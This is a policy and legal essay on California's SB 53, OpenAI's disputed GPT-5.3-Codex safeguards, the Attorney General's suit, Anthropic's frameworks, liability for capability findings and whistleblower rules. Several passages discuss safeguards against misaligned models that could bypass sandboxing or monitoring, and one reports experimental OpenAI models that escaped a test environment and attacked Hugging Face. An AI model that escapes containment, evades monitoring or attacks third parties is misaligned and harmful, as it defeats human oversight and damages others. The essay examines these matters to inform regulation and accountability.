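SB 53 legally binds a developer to whatever it has promised to do at the capability level it finds its model has reached. The law specifies no capability levels or safeguards of its own.

According to a summary of the act on the website PolicyRisk, large developers also may not misstate whether they are complying with their frameworks. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers what a company says about its compliance, but not a failure to comply.

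Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer is liable for a penalty if it does not publish or file a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, though people harmed by a model may have other claims.

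The section does not define what counts as one violation. A company that went without a promised safeguard for 30 days might have committed one violation or thirty, so the maximum penalty might be $1 million or $30 million. For the smallest developer the duty covers, with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

SB 53 does not penalise a developer simply for wrongly finding that its model is below a threshold. The Attorney General would have to show something more, such as that the developer skipped a test its framework promised or described the result in a materially misleading way. This protects a careful company that makes an honest mistake, which is fair because the evidence is usually ambiguous. It also protects a company whose framework describes its tests so loosely that nobody could show it had skipped one.

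### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over the duty began on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced and usable flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes one test for each skill, with a preset passing score called a canary threshold. Every earlier model had missed at least one of these scores, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.

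The clearest gain was in simulated networks, where the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On the consistency test, which used 34 flawed web applications, the new model succeeded in 90% of attempts and the old one in 87%. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, so a difference of about three attempts out of 102 may have contributed to the new model's higher rating.

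OpenAI regards passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra, gave GPT-5.3-Codex long, multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI therefore had no definite evidence that the model was High, but it could not rule this out, so it applied its safeguards against misuse, including monitoring and identity checks for heavy users of the advanced hacking functions.

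The dispute concerned other safeguards, those against a misaligned model. OpenAI's framework attaches them to a High rating in cybersecurity when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. OpenAI monitored its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

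In a note beside that concession, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

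The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the company was "confident in our compliance". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

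### The framework's wording and the two readings

Four passages in OpenAI's framework of April 2025 bear on the question.

| Passage | What it provides | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High in cybersecurity | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment | Midas Project: large-scale internal use is the only condition |
| Risk from High in cybersecurity | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine control of all other risks | OpenAI: the safeguards address a danger that takes both abilities |
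| Potential response to long-range autonomy | A misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any category | Unclear: this could mean every High model or only autonomous ones |
| Claims a company can make about a misaligned model | The model cannot carry out tasks autonomously | Midas Project: lack of autonomy is an argument to make in the report, which OpenAI still has to write |

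The first passage, taken alone, supports the Midas Project, because OpenAI wrote one condition into that line and could easily have added a second. OpenAI's reading makes better sense of the table as a whole, because the neighbouring column gives the purpose of the safeguards. Under the framework, staff are also meant to work out how the harm could plausibly occur before they choose safeguards, and the column of safeguards is headed "guidelines". But a line that begins with "require" is hard to treat as optional.

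The last passage suggests how OpenAI could have satisfied both readings. If it was confident that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, it could have made that argument in a safeguards report on misalignment and submitted it to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI told Nolan that the group had confirmed the judgement about autonomy, so the report may have been the main thing missing. It would still have mattered, because it would have had to describe the remaining risk and the limits of the monitoring.

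Even on OpenAI's reading, its case depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy. Irregular's result supports that claim, but OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark of command-line work. Some other evidence in the system card suggests otherwise. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the model still producing new results after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

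OpenAI also used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that rating, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy because the model had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would have been very difficult to rule autonomy out confidently without a good test.

The two abilities also overlap. A model can qualify as High by automating a cyberattack from start to finish against reasonably defended targets, and OpenAI said it could not rule this out. A model that could do that would come close to meeting the definition of long-range autonomy, which gives a cyberattack as its example. Long-range autonomy requires somewhat more, including tricking people when necessary, so OpenAI's position is not contradictory, but the difference between the two abilities is small.

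The Midas Project has the better argument on the published evidence. A court might still find OpenAI's reading of the framework reasonable, in which case the good-faith exception would protect the company's statements about its compliance. The exception would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, although a sincere misreading would probably count towards a lower penalty.

OpenAI could also have argued that no safeguard was compulsory. Its framework attaches duties to models that cross a threshold, OpenAI never found that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed one, and a precautionary designation may not count. OpenAI's published answers don't make this argument, which would have been awkward because the company had announced that the designation was "activating the associated safeguards". The same uncertainty about precautionary designations later surrounded the duty to halt work on Astra.

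### What the Attorney General has done since

In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The steps Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced since then concern a different event, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by experimental OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with California law. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quotes Bonta as saying the office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

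On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Much like the Midas Project, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that its safeguards were sound. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's penalties. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

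Other models carried out the attack, so it does not show that OpenAI should have applied the disputed safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. But it was close to the danger that OpenAI's framework uses to justify those safeguards, a model getting past sandboxing or monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that its internal monitoring reviewed actions too late to prevent harm.

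Bonta also alleges that OpenAI gave little in response to the subpoenas beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and would not give details of every incident it knew of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If Bonta's account is right, challenging a capability determination would be even harder for the state, since most of the relevant evidence is in internal reports. Under SB 53, the confidential summaries on internal use also go to the Office of Emergency Services, while the Attorney General has the power to sue.

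### Anthropic's two frameworks

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said this would be its framework under SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them.

Anthropic keeps its legal promises in a separate document from its voluntary policy, which makes the scope of its legal duty clearer. OpenAI's dispute was about the Preparedness Framework, a policy it wrote in April 2025, months before SB 53 became law. A company with separate documents can draft its legal promises knowing they can be enforced, and can experiment with its voluntary policy without risking a penalty whenever an experiment fails. Anthropic issued five versions of its voluntary policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

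The two documents also cover different dangers. The compliance framework has tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control. The voluntary policy also covers misaligned systems and chemical and biological weapons, but it no longer has thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons. It adds a threshold for automated research, which is not among the risks in Anthropic's description of the compliance framework. Anthropic's most disputed finding, that its July models had not doubled the pace of AI progress, therefore seems to fall outside SB 53's requirement that a developer follow its framework. If METR is right that those models may have crossed the threshold, Anthropic may have failed to act on its voluntary policy, but it probably has not broken that requirement.

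The phrase "catastrophic risk" has two meanings. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses it for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. SB 53's definition covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. A model that could help a small group carry out a chemical attack that kills 200 people could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the statute but not under the policy. Readers of a Risk Report that rates catastrophic risk as very low need to know which meaning applies.

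When the compliance framework and the voluntary policy set different thresholds, the legal consequences depend on which is stricter. If a model passes a tier in the compliance framework but not the matching threshold in the voluntary policy, Anthropic must still apply whatever the compliance framework promises for that tier, even if it has prominently announced that the model is below the voluntary threshold. If the voluntary threshold is stricter, ignoring it does not breach the adherence duty. But SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whichever document a company is describing, so a developer could violate the law by announcing that it was following its voluntary policy when it was not.

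Anthropic argued that laws like SB 53 ensure that companies cannot quietly abandon such commitments. This is true of promises in the compliance framework but much less true of those in the voluntary policy, as Anthropic showed when it rewrote its own policy in February 2026 and openly explained the rewrite. Another company could use the same arrangement to keep its ambitious promises in the voluntary document and only modest ones in the binding one.

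That risk is a reason to watch the gap between the documents, but I would not force companies to merge them. If companies could be penalized for breaking any voluntary promise, they would probably make fewer.

### Changing the rule before applying it

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without first amending its framework. In the system card, it explained what it had intended the framework to mean and promised to make this explicit in a later version. If the explanation was only a clarification, no further steps were needed, but a material change would have required OpenAI to publish a revised framework with its reasons within 30 days, by 7 March. The April 2025 text was still in force on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

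If OpenAI had instead added the words about autonomy to the safeguards column on 4 February, the Midas Project would have had no case that it broke its framework the next day. SB 53 therefore treats a company that leaves an inconvenient sentence in place more harshly than one that removes it in time. Because the company has 30 days to publish the change, outsiders might judge a release for up to a month against a text the company no longer applied. It is unclear whether a developer may rely on an amendment it hasn't yet published, and a court could reasonably hold it to the public version.

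Companies need to be able to correct their frameworks quickly, sometimes to make them stricter. A better rule would let a developer tighten a threshold or safeguard immediately, but apply a looser version only to models it starts testing after publishing the change. Under that rule, OpenAI could have clarified its wording for its next model, but for GPT-5.3-Codex it would have had to either meet the stricter reading or openly defend its own.

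### Whether the duty discourages precaution

A precautionary designation is evidence that a developer took a danger seriously before it had proof. If something later goes wrong, a company that designated its model and applied the safeguards is in a much better position than one that dismissed the same test results. But the designation also creates duties, which the developer can avoid by finding that the model has not reached the threshold.

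OpenAI could reasonably have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was not High, since the tests it passed were not sufficient for that rating and it had solved none of Irregular's long scenarios. OpenAI faced the allegation that it had left out the safeguards attached to High only because it had cautiously given the model that rating.

The penalties are too small to remove this incentive. Suppose a developer expects a 10% chance that the state would successfully challenge a finding of "not reached" and obtain one maximum penalty:

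0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

At the 20% overhead that OpenAI estimated for Astra, monitoring costs more than $100,000 once the monitored work uses more than $500,000 of computing, a small amount for a frontier developer. Even if the developer were certain to pay the full penalty, paying it would be cheaper than monitoring once the monitored work used more than $5 million of computing. Monitoring is only part of the cost. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI said its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

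This calculation leaves out much of what a company would worry about, such as lawsuits under other laws, lost customers and the reaction of its own staff. There is also little public evidence that the dispute made OpenAI less willing to designate models. It later rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and Astra Critical, even though the Critical rating was a considerable burden on the company. That is reassuring about OpenAI, but a company that quietly settled on "not reached" to avoid the duties would leave no comparable record.

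The pressure may instead affect what companies promise. OpenAI accepted the cautious rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, then interpreted the attached duties narrowly. A company drafting a framework today can limit its duties in advance by promising less at each level or by using phrases such as "as appropriate". SB 53 sets no minimum that would prevent this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", along with communicating honestly about the plan and not violating it.

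One way to weaken the incentive is to tie some safeguards to evidence that is harder to reinterpret, such as a model reaching every test score its developer set in advance. The developer would then owe the safeguards whatever rating it chose, though it might respond by setting the scores higher. Another is to require basic protections whatever the rating. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted a technology executive, Darren Kimura, who doubted that competitors could absorb the costs as easily as OpenAI. Still, if the law required monitoring of every large new model, a developer could no longer avoid that expense by rating its model below a threshold.

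## Liability that a recorded finding can create

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, but people injured with a model's help can sue its developer for much more. The developer then normally has to give them its relevant internal documents, a process American courts call discovery. Test logs, capability reports and records of a committee's doubts can all become evidence. As of early December 2026, no court had decided what a capability determination proves in such a case, so lawyers must reason from cases about other products and from early-stage suits.

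The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting are the closest example of an AI developer being sued over a recorded finding. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the small British Columbia town. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. The plaintiffs allege that the company's investigators had found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected the recommendation (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI's chief executive has apologised for not alerting the police. The company argues that the cases belong in Canadian courts (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting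 lawsuits*, 2026).

That alleged finding was about one user rather than what a model can do, but the plaintiffs use it as they would a capability finding, to show that the company knew of a danger. On 3 December a federal judge refused to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge allowed only narrow redactions, including for exchanges about making weapons. A developer therefore can't count on keeping an embarrassing record from the public, though a court may well protect the hazardous details of a biology test.

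### One attack and three records

Suppose an extortionist with modest technical skill uses a model to find and exploit a flaw in a hospital group's software. The hospitals lose their computer systems for nine days, three patients die because their treatment is delayed, and their families sue the developer. In each version of this case, the model has the same abilities and only the developer's records differ.

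- Alder wrote "threshold reached, safeguards added". It introduced monitoring and identity checks, which the attacker got past with a stolen login.
- Birch wrote "could not rule out". It introduced monitoring but postponed identity checks until it had finished a further study.
- Cedar wrote "not assessed", because its staff considered the model a minor update.

### Negligence

A developer is negligent if it owes people a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care against a harm it could foresee, and injures them as a result. Alder can hardly deny that it foresaw this kind of attack, since its threshold describes one. Birch's doubt helps it little, because a company can foresee a harm it thinks unlikely. Cedar can say it didn't know, but courts also ask what a reasonable company would have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US appeals court upheld a verdict against asbestos manufacturers,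 holding that they had to know what an expert would know about their products and had a duty to test those products.

Asbestos injured workers directly, though, whereas a criminal chose to attack the hospitals. A stranger's deliberate crime often relieves others of liability, but not if the risk of that crime is what made their conduct careless. A capability threshold describes such a crime in writing, so a finding that a model has reached it could weaken one of the developer's best defences, that the criminal was responsible for the harm.

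California's best-known case on failing to prevent someone else's violence is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which a patient told a therapist that he intended to kill a woman and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient is seriously dangerous. Fortune (2026) discussed applying this rule to AI companies and observed that a duty to act is easier to justify for them because they have weaker confidentiality duties than therapists, but that violence is hard to predict. *Tarasoff* fits the Tumbler Ridge suits better than the hospital case because OpenAI had allegedly identified a dangerous person, while a capability finding identifies neither an attacker nor a victim.

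If a model attacks someone on its own, the developer cannot blame an outside criminal. A nonprofit sued OpenAI on this basis over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company knew its agents lacked proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

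Judges and scholars sometimes express reasonable care through a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. It is careless to skip a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* times the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

This resembles the decision rule for precautionary designations, and it turns a developer's own probability estimate into evidence. If Birch recorded a 10% chance that the model was dangerous, and estimated the expected loss from leaving a dangerous model unchecked at fifty times the cost of identity checks, then *P* × *L* is five times *B*. By its own figures, Birch should have introduced the checks at once. Publishing such estimates would give outsiders more information about a determination, but the liability risk gives a developer's lawyers a reason to advise against it.

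Juries usually hear a looser instruction about what a reasonably careful company would do. There is no settled standard for AI developers, whose frameworks differ, and few people outside the companies can judge the tests. Alder's documented safeguards are good evidence of care even though they failed. Cedar could point out that developers commonly skip full assessments for small updates, as Google DeepMind's framework allows, but it would need a basis for calling this update small.

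A company's breach of its own rules is usually evidence of carelessness but not proof of it. Plaintiffs may also claim "negligent undertaking", the theory that a company that takes on a protective task has to perform it carefully. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a man who survived a suicide attempt after long conversations with ChatGPT makes this claim among others. The hospital families could argue that a published safety framework is such an undertaking, but no court has decided whether it is.

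### Whether the model made the difference

The families must also connect the deaths to the model, which generally means showing that the attack would probably not have succeeded without it. Suppose that a trial finds that people with the model succeed *R* times as often as people without it. Out of every *R* successes with the model, one would have happened anyway, so the chance that a particular success depended on the model is

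(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

The result is above one-half only if *R* is more than 2, so some American courts have looked for a doubling of risk in drug and chemical cases. If Anthropic's uplift ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4 had measured successful attacks instead of marks for written plans, the result would be about 60%. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.4 from their laboratory tasks, which gives 29%.

A High rating does not settle whether the model caused a particular attack. In biology, OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, but a court would want to know what else the attacker could have used, including rivals' models and open-weight ones. The attacker's conversations with the model may be better evidence than any measure of average uplift. If they show where the attacker got stuck and how the model solved the problem, the victims' families may not need an uplift trial. The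 developer of a hosted model usually has those logs, but the developer of a model that the attacker downloaded does not.

Cedar's failure to test could help it on this point, because the families would have no uplift ratio to cite unless they paid experts to produce one.

### Product liability

Under product liability law, the families could argue that the model's design was defective or that the developer gave inadequate warnings. In many states, they could win the design claim without showing that anyone was careless. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

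Customers pay for a model's ability to find software flaws, so it isn't obviously a defect, and the argument would be mostly about safeguards. In California, if plaintiffs show that a product's design caused their injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Alder could use its assessment to do this. Birch's file would show that a safer design was available and perhaps what it cost. Cedar would have to prove that the benefits outweigh risks it hadn't measured.

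Plaintiffs already use developers' test records against them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, refer to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in their *First Amended Complaint* and allege that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week. They also cite the later GPT-5 system card to challenge the earlier results. GPT-4o had scored 100% on a self-harm test that they say consisted of single questions, but it scored 73.5% when OpenAI retested it over several exchanges for the GPT-5 card.

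Those scores measure how the model answered users, and neither is a finding that GPT-4o had reached High or Critical. But a capability rating can be challenged in the same way, because a developer that retests an old model with better elicitation may create evidence that its original finding was wrong. The developer has less reason to publish that comparison once a suit like the Raines' has used one.

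The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

### Punitive damages

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish the defendant. In California, plaintiffs can get them by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety in a despicable way. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards. Safety frameworks can make that involvement easier to prove, because they send capability findings to senior people for a decision.

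In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages after a Ford Pinto caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The trial judge had reduced the award from the jury's $125 million. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness in the fuel system, and the fixes were cheap. The court criticised Ford for weighing lives against profits when it put off the fixes.

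The families would compare Birch to Ford, since Birch also had a warning, knew of a fix and chose to wait. Birch could answer that Ford's engineers had watched fuel tanks rupture, while Birch's own tests were indirect and led it to add some protection. Alder acted on its finding, so punitive damages are unlikely unless it largely failed to put its safeguards into practice. Cedar could say that it never consciously disregarded a danger it hadn't identified. That defence would fail if a message were found in which staff said they had skipped the tests for fear of the result.

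*Grimshaw* is also a warning for any developer that writes down its decision rule. A jury might think it callous to weigh the cost of safeguards against the expected harm, even when the developer's calculation leads it to recommend adding them.

Plaintiffs suing over ChatGPT already describe missing tests as deliberate misconduct. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks attributes a mental health crisis partly to OpenAI's "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". In a separate suit, a woman's ex-boyfriend allegedly used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Attorney Nathan Mubasher told the Daily Journal that the most striking allegation was that a person had reactivated the ex-boyfriend's account "with full information",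 which is harder to defend than the AI's behaviour. An executive who approves a release after reading a capability report is in a similar position.

### Statements to investors and consumers

A finding can also make a company's other statements misleading, for example when the company describes something as a mere possibility after it has already happened. Staff at Google discovered that a bug had exposed users' private data, and an internal memo warned of the consequences, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the investors' claim that they had been misled proceed.

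Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a draft registration statement for a public share offering, but gave no date for the sale (Anthropic, 2026). The State of AI, a website, points out that the risk warnings in a prospectus are legal representations to people deciding whether to buy the stock. If Alder told investors that its models "could" one day reach a dangerous level after its committee had found that one already had, its position would resemble Alphabet's. Birch would be exposed to liability if it told them the model was below the threshold, and Cedar could be if it said that it assesses every new model.

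No court has decided whether a capability determination matters enough to investors that a company must disclose it. A determination that delays a release or interrupts training probably does. The answer is less clear for a case like Anthropic's public statement in August about the pace of its research, which was consistent with its private estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

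Consumer-protection suits also rely on companies' public statements. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging deceptive practices in the launch of ChatGPT. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the defendants' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement in its amended prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

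Private plaintiffs under that law generally have to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm they fear hasn't happened yet. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that such suits could succeed before a disaster. Still, the complaint shows how a public warning protects a developer against the charge that it deceived people about the danger, but also helps prove that the developer knew about it.

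### The incentive to avoid knowledge

A company that worried only about lawsuits might conclude that Cedar had the best file. Its expected liability is the chance of an attack, times the chance of losing in court, times the damages. Suppose that damages would be $2 billion, that Cedar faces a 2% chance of an attack, and that it would lose 30% of the time because the families would struggle to prove what it knew:

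0.02 × 0.30 × $2 billion = $12 million

Suppose that Alder's finding raises its chance of losing to 50% but that its safeguards halve the chance of an attack:

0.01 × 0.50 × $2 billion = $10 million

Alder's exposure is $2 million lower, but that saving wouldn't pay for its safeguards. If courts treated a failure to test as harshly as a finding, Cedar would also lose half the time and its exposure would rise to $20 million. A company that found the danger and did nothing would face $56 million, assuming a 70% chance of losing and punitive damages that doubled the bill. On these invented numbers, liability strongly discourages a company from ignoring a finding but only weakly encourages it to make one. The encouragement is weaker still if a catastrophe would bankrupt the company, because it would never pay the damages beyond its assets and insurance.

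Rules that require developers to assess their models help to correct this. Failing to assess a model can itself breach SB 53 or the EU Code of Practice, and the families could cite that breach as evidence of carelessness. The rules work less well against a company that runs cursory tests, because SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests.

A vague report protects a company less than it seems to. Evaluation scores, messages and employees' testimony can still show what the company knew, and the report gives it little evidence that it took care. A clear explanation of a difficult decision would probably serve the company better, even if the decision turned out to be wrong.

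A company can also route its findings through lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects material that a company prepares for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so sending a model's test score to a lawyer doesn't make the score secret. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's law firm had arranged the work, but the court found that the bank would have needed a very similar report even without litigation.

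Capability reports look even harder to protect with legal privilege, since developers need them to decide on safeguards and release. Sharing a report with outside evaluators such as METR could also forfeit the privilege. No court has ruled on whether privilege covers a capability report. Claiming it could do damage even if the claim failed, because lawyers would want fewer people to see the report, and the people excluded might have noticed a mistake.

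American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove earlier carelessness, partly so that fear of lawsuits won't discourage repairs. The rule doesn't cover precautions taken before the accident, as nearly all precautionary designations are. Legislators could extend it to these designations, so that the families could use Birch's test results but not treat its designation as an admission.

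### Bills that would limit or preserve liability

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would offer developers much broader protection. Cutinello reported that it was an initiative of OpenAI. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before release. Critical harms are those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

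The shield would not protect Alder, Birch or Cedar, because a person directed the attack and three people died. A developer whose model helped someone kill 99 people with a chemical weapon would face ordinary negligence claims, but if 100 died, the families would have to prove recklessness. The bill would also favor developers that know less about their models' risks, because recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk, which is easier to prove against a company that has recorded one. A developer could also skip the protocol and the report if it did not reasonably foresee that a model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated, which is close to Cedar's excuse.

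The requirement to follow the protocol applies only before release, so on a literal reading a developer could let its monitoring lapse afterwards and keep the shield, unless the lapse was reckless. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI liability, told Fortune (2026) that the bill required very little in return for "near total protection from liability". OpenAI defended the approach as a way to reduce serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

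A safe harbour could encourage developers to test and record what they find, but only if it depended on how well they had done so. SB 3444 asks for a high-level summary of the tests and an "illustrative" summary of the actions a company might take, which would let developers set their own standard of care before any court has defined one. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), takes the opposite approach and would set out how people can sue AI developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties.

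Anthropic (2026) has proposed a federal framework under which following the rules would give developers no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability, and people could still bring claims under state law. A developer that did not conduct a required evaluation would face civil penalties that grow with repeated violations and with its worldwide revenue. Because those penalties would apply even if no one was hurt, Cedar would have had a reason to test its model before the attack.

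## Staff who dispute a determination

An employee who thinks a determination is wrong can object before the model is released, while the developer can still change it, whereas lawsuits normally come after someone has been hurt. The staff who ran the tests know which runs failed, how hard they tried to make the model succeed and which results were left out of the summary. The executives who approve the determination mostly read that summary, and a regulator may get a shorter one. Because the determination is partly subjective, an objection may also be the only sign that someone with the same evidence reached a different conclusion.

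Disagreement can also disappear without anyone suppressing it. Five Anthropic staff gave survey answers about Claude Opus 4.6 that suggested a higher risk, but the disagreement disappeared after the company went back to them.

### Internal channels and the disputes of 2024

Disputes at OpenAI in 2024 did much to shape current rules on dissent. According to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), the company rushed safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a May release date, although employees had raised concerns about the schedule. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful. In July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. OpenAI had also asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism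 of the company, but dropped them from its standard exit papers after they became public in May.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, covered another case from that year, the firing of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had objected to a document he shared with outside researchers for comment. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter on the right to warn the public. They wanted companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In a letter on Sen. Schatz's website, senators asked OpenAI whether it followed the strict non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

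Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now addresses several of these problems. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Under the 2025 version, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer could go to the board instead. Anthropic also promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop people from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that the clause exists.

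OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company is carrying it out, under a separate Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI commits to investigating these reports and correcting any problems it confirms.

Both channels work best for an employee who thinks the company broke its rules. At Anthropic, an employee who thinks the company followed every rule and still got the answer wrong can comment on the draft Risk Report, but the policy describes no similar path for objecting to findings that come out between reports.

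### Who and what SB 53 protects

SB 53 added whistleblower rules to California's Labor Code that forbid frontier developers of any size to retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or to use a contract or policy to prevent those disclosures. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In the text reproduced by AGORA, the whistleblower rules define such an incident slightly more broadly than the rules on company reporting do. Their definition includes theft of a model's weights that causes only property damage, and the model does not have to be a frontier model.

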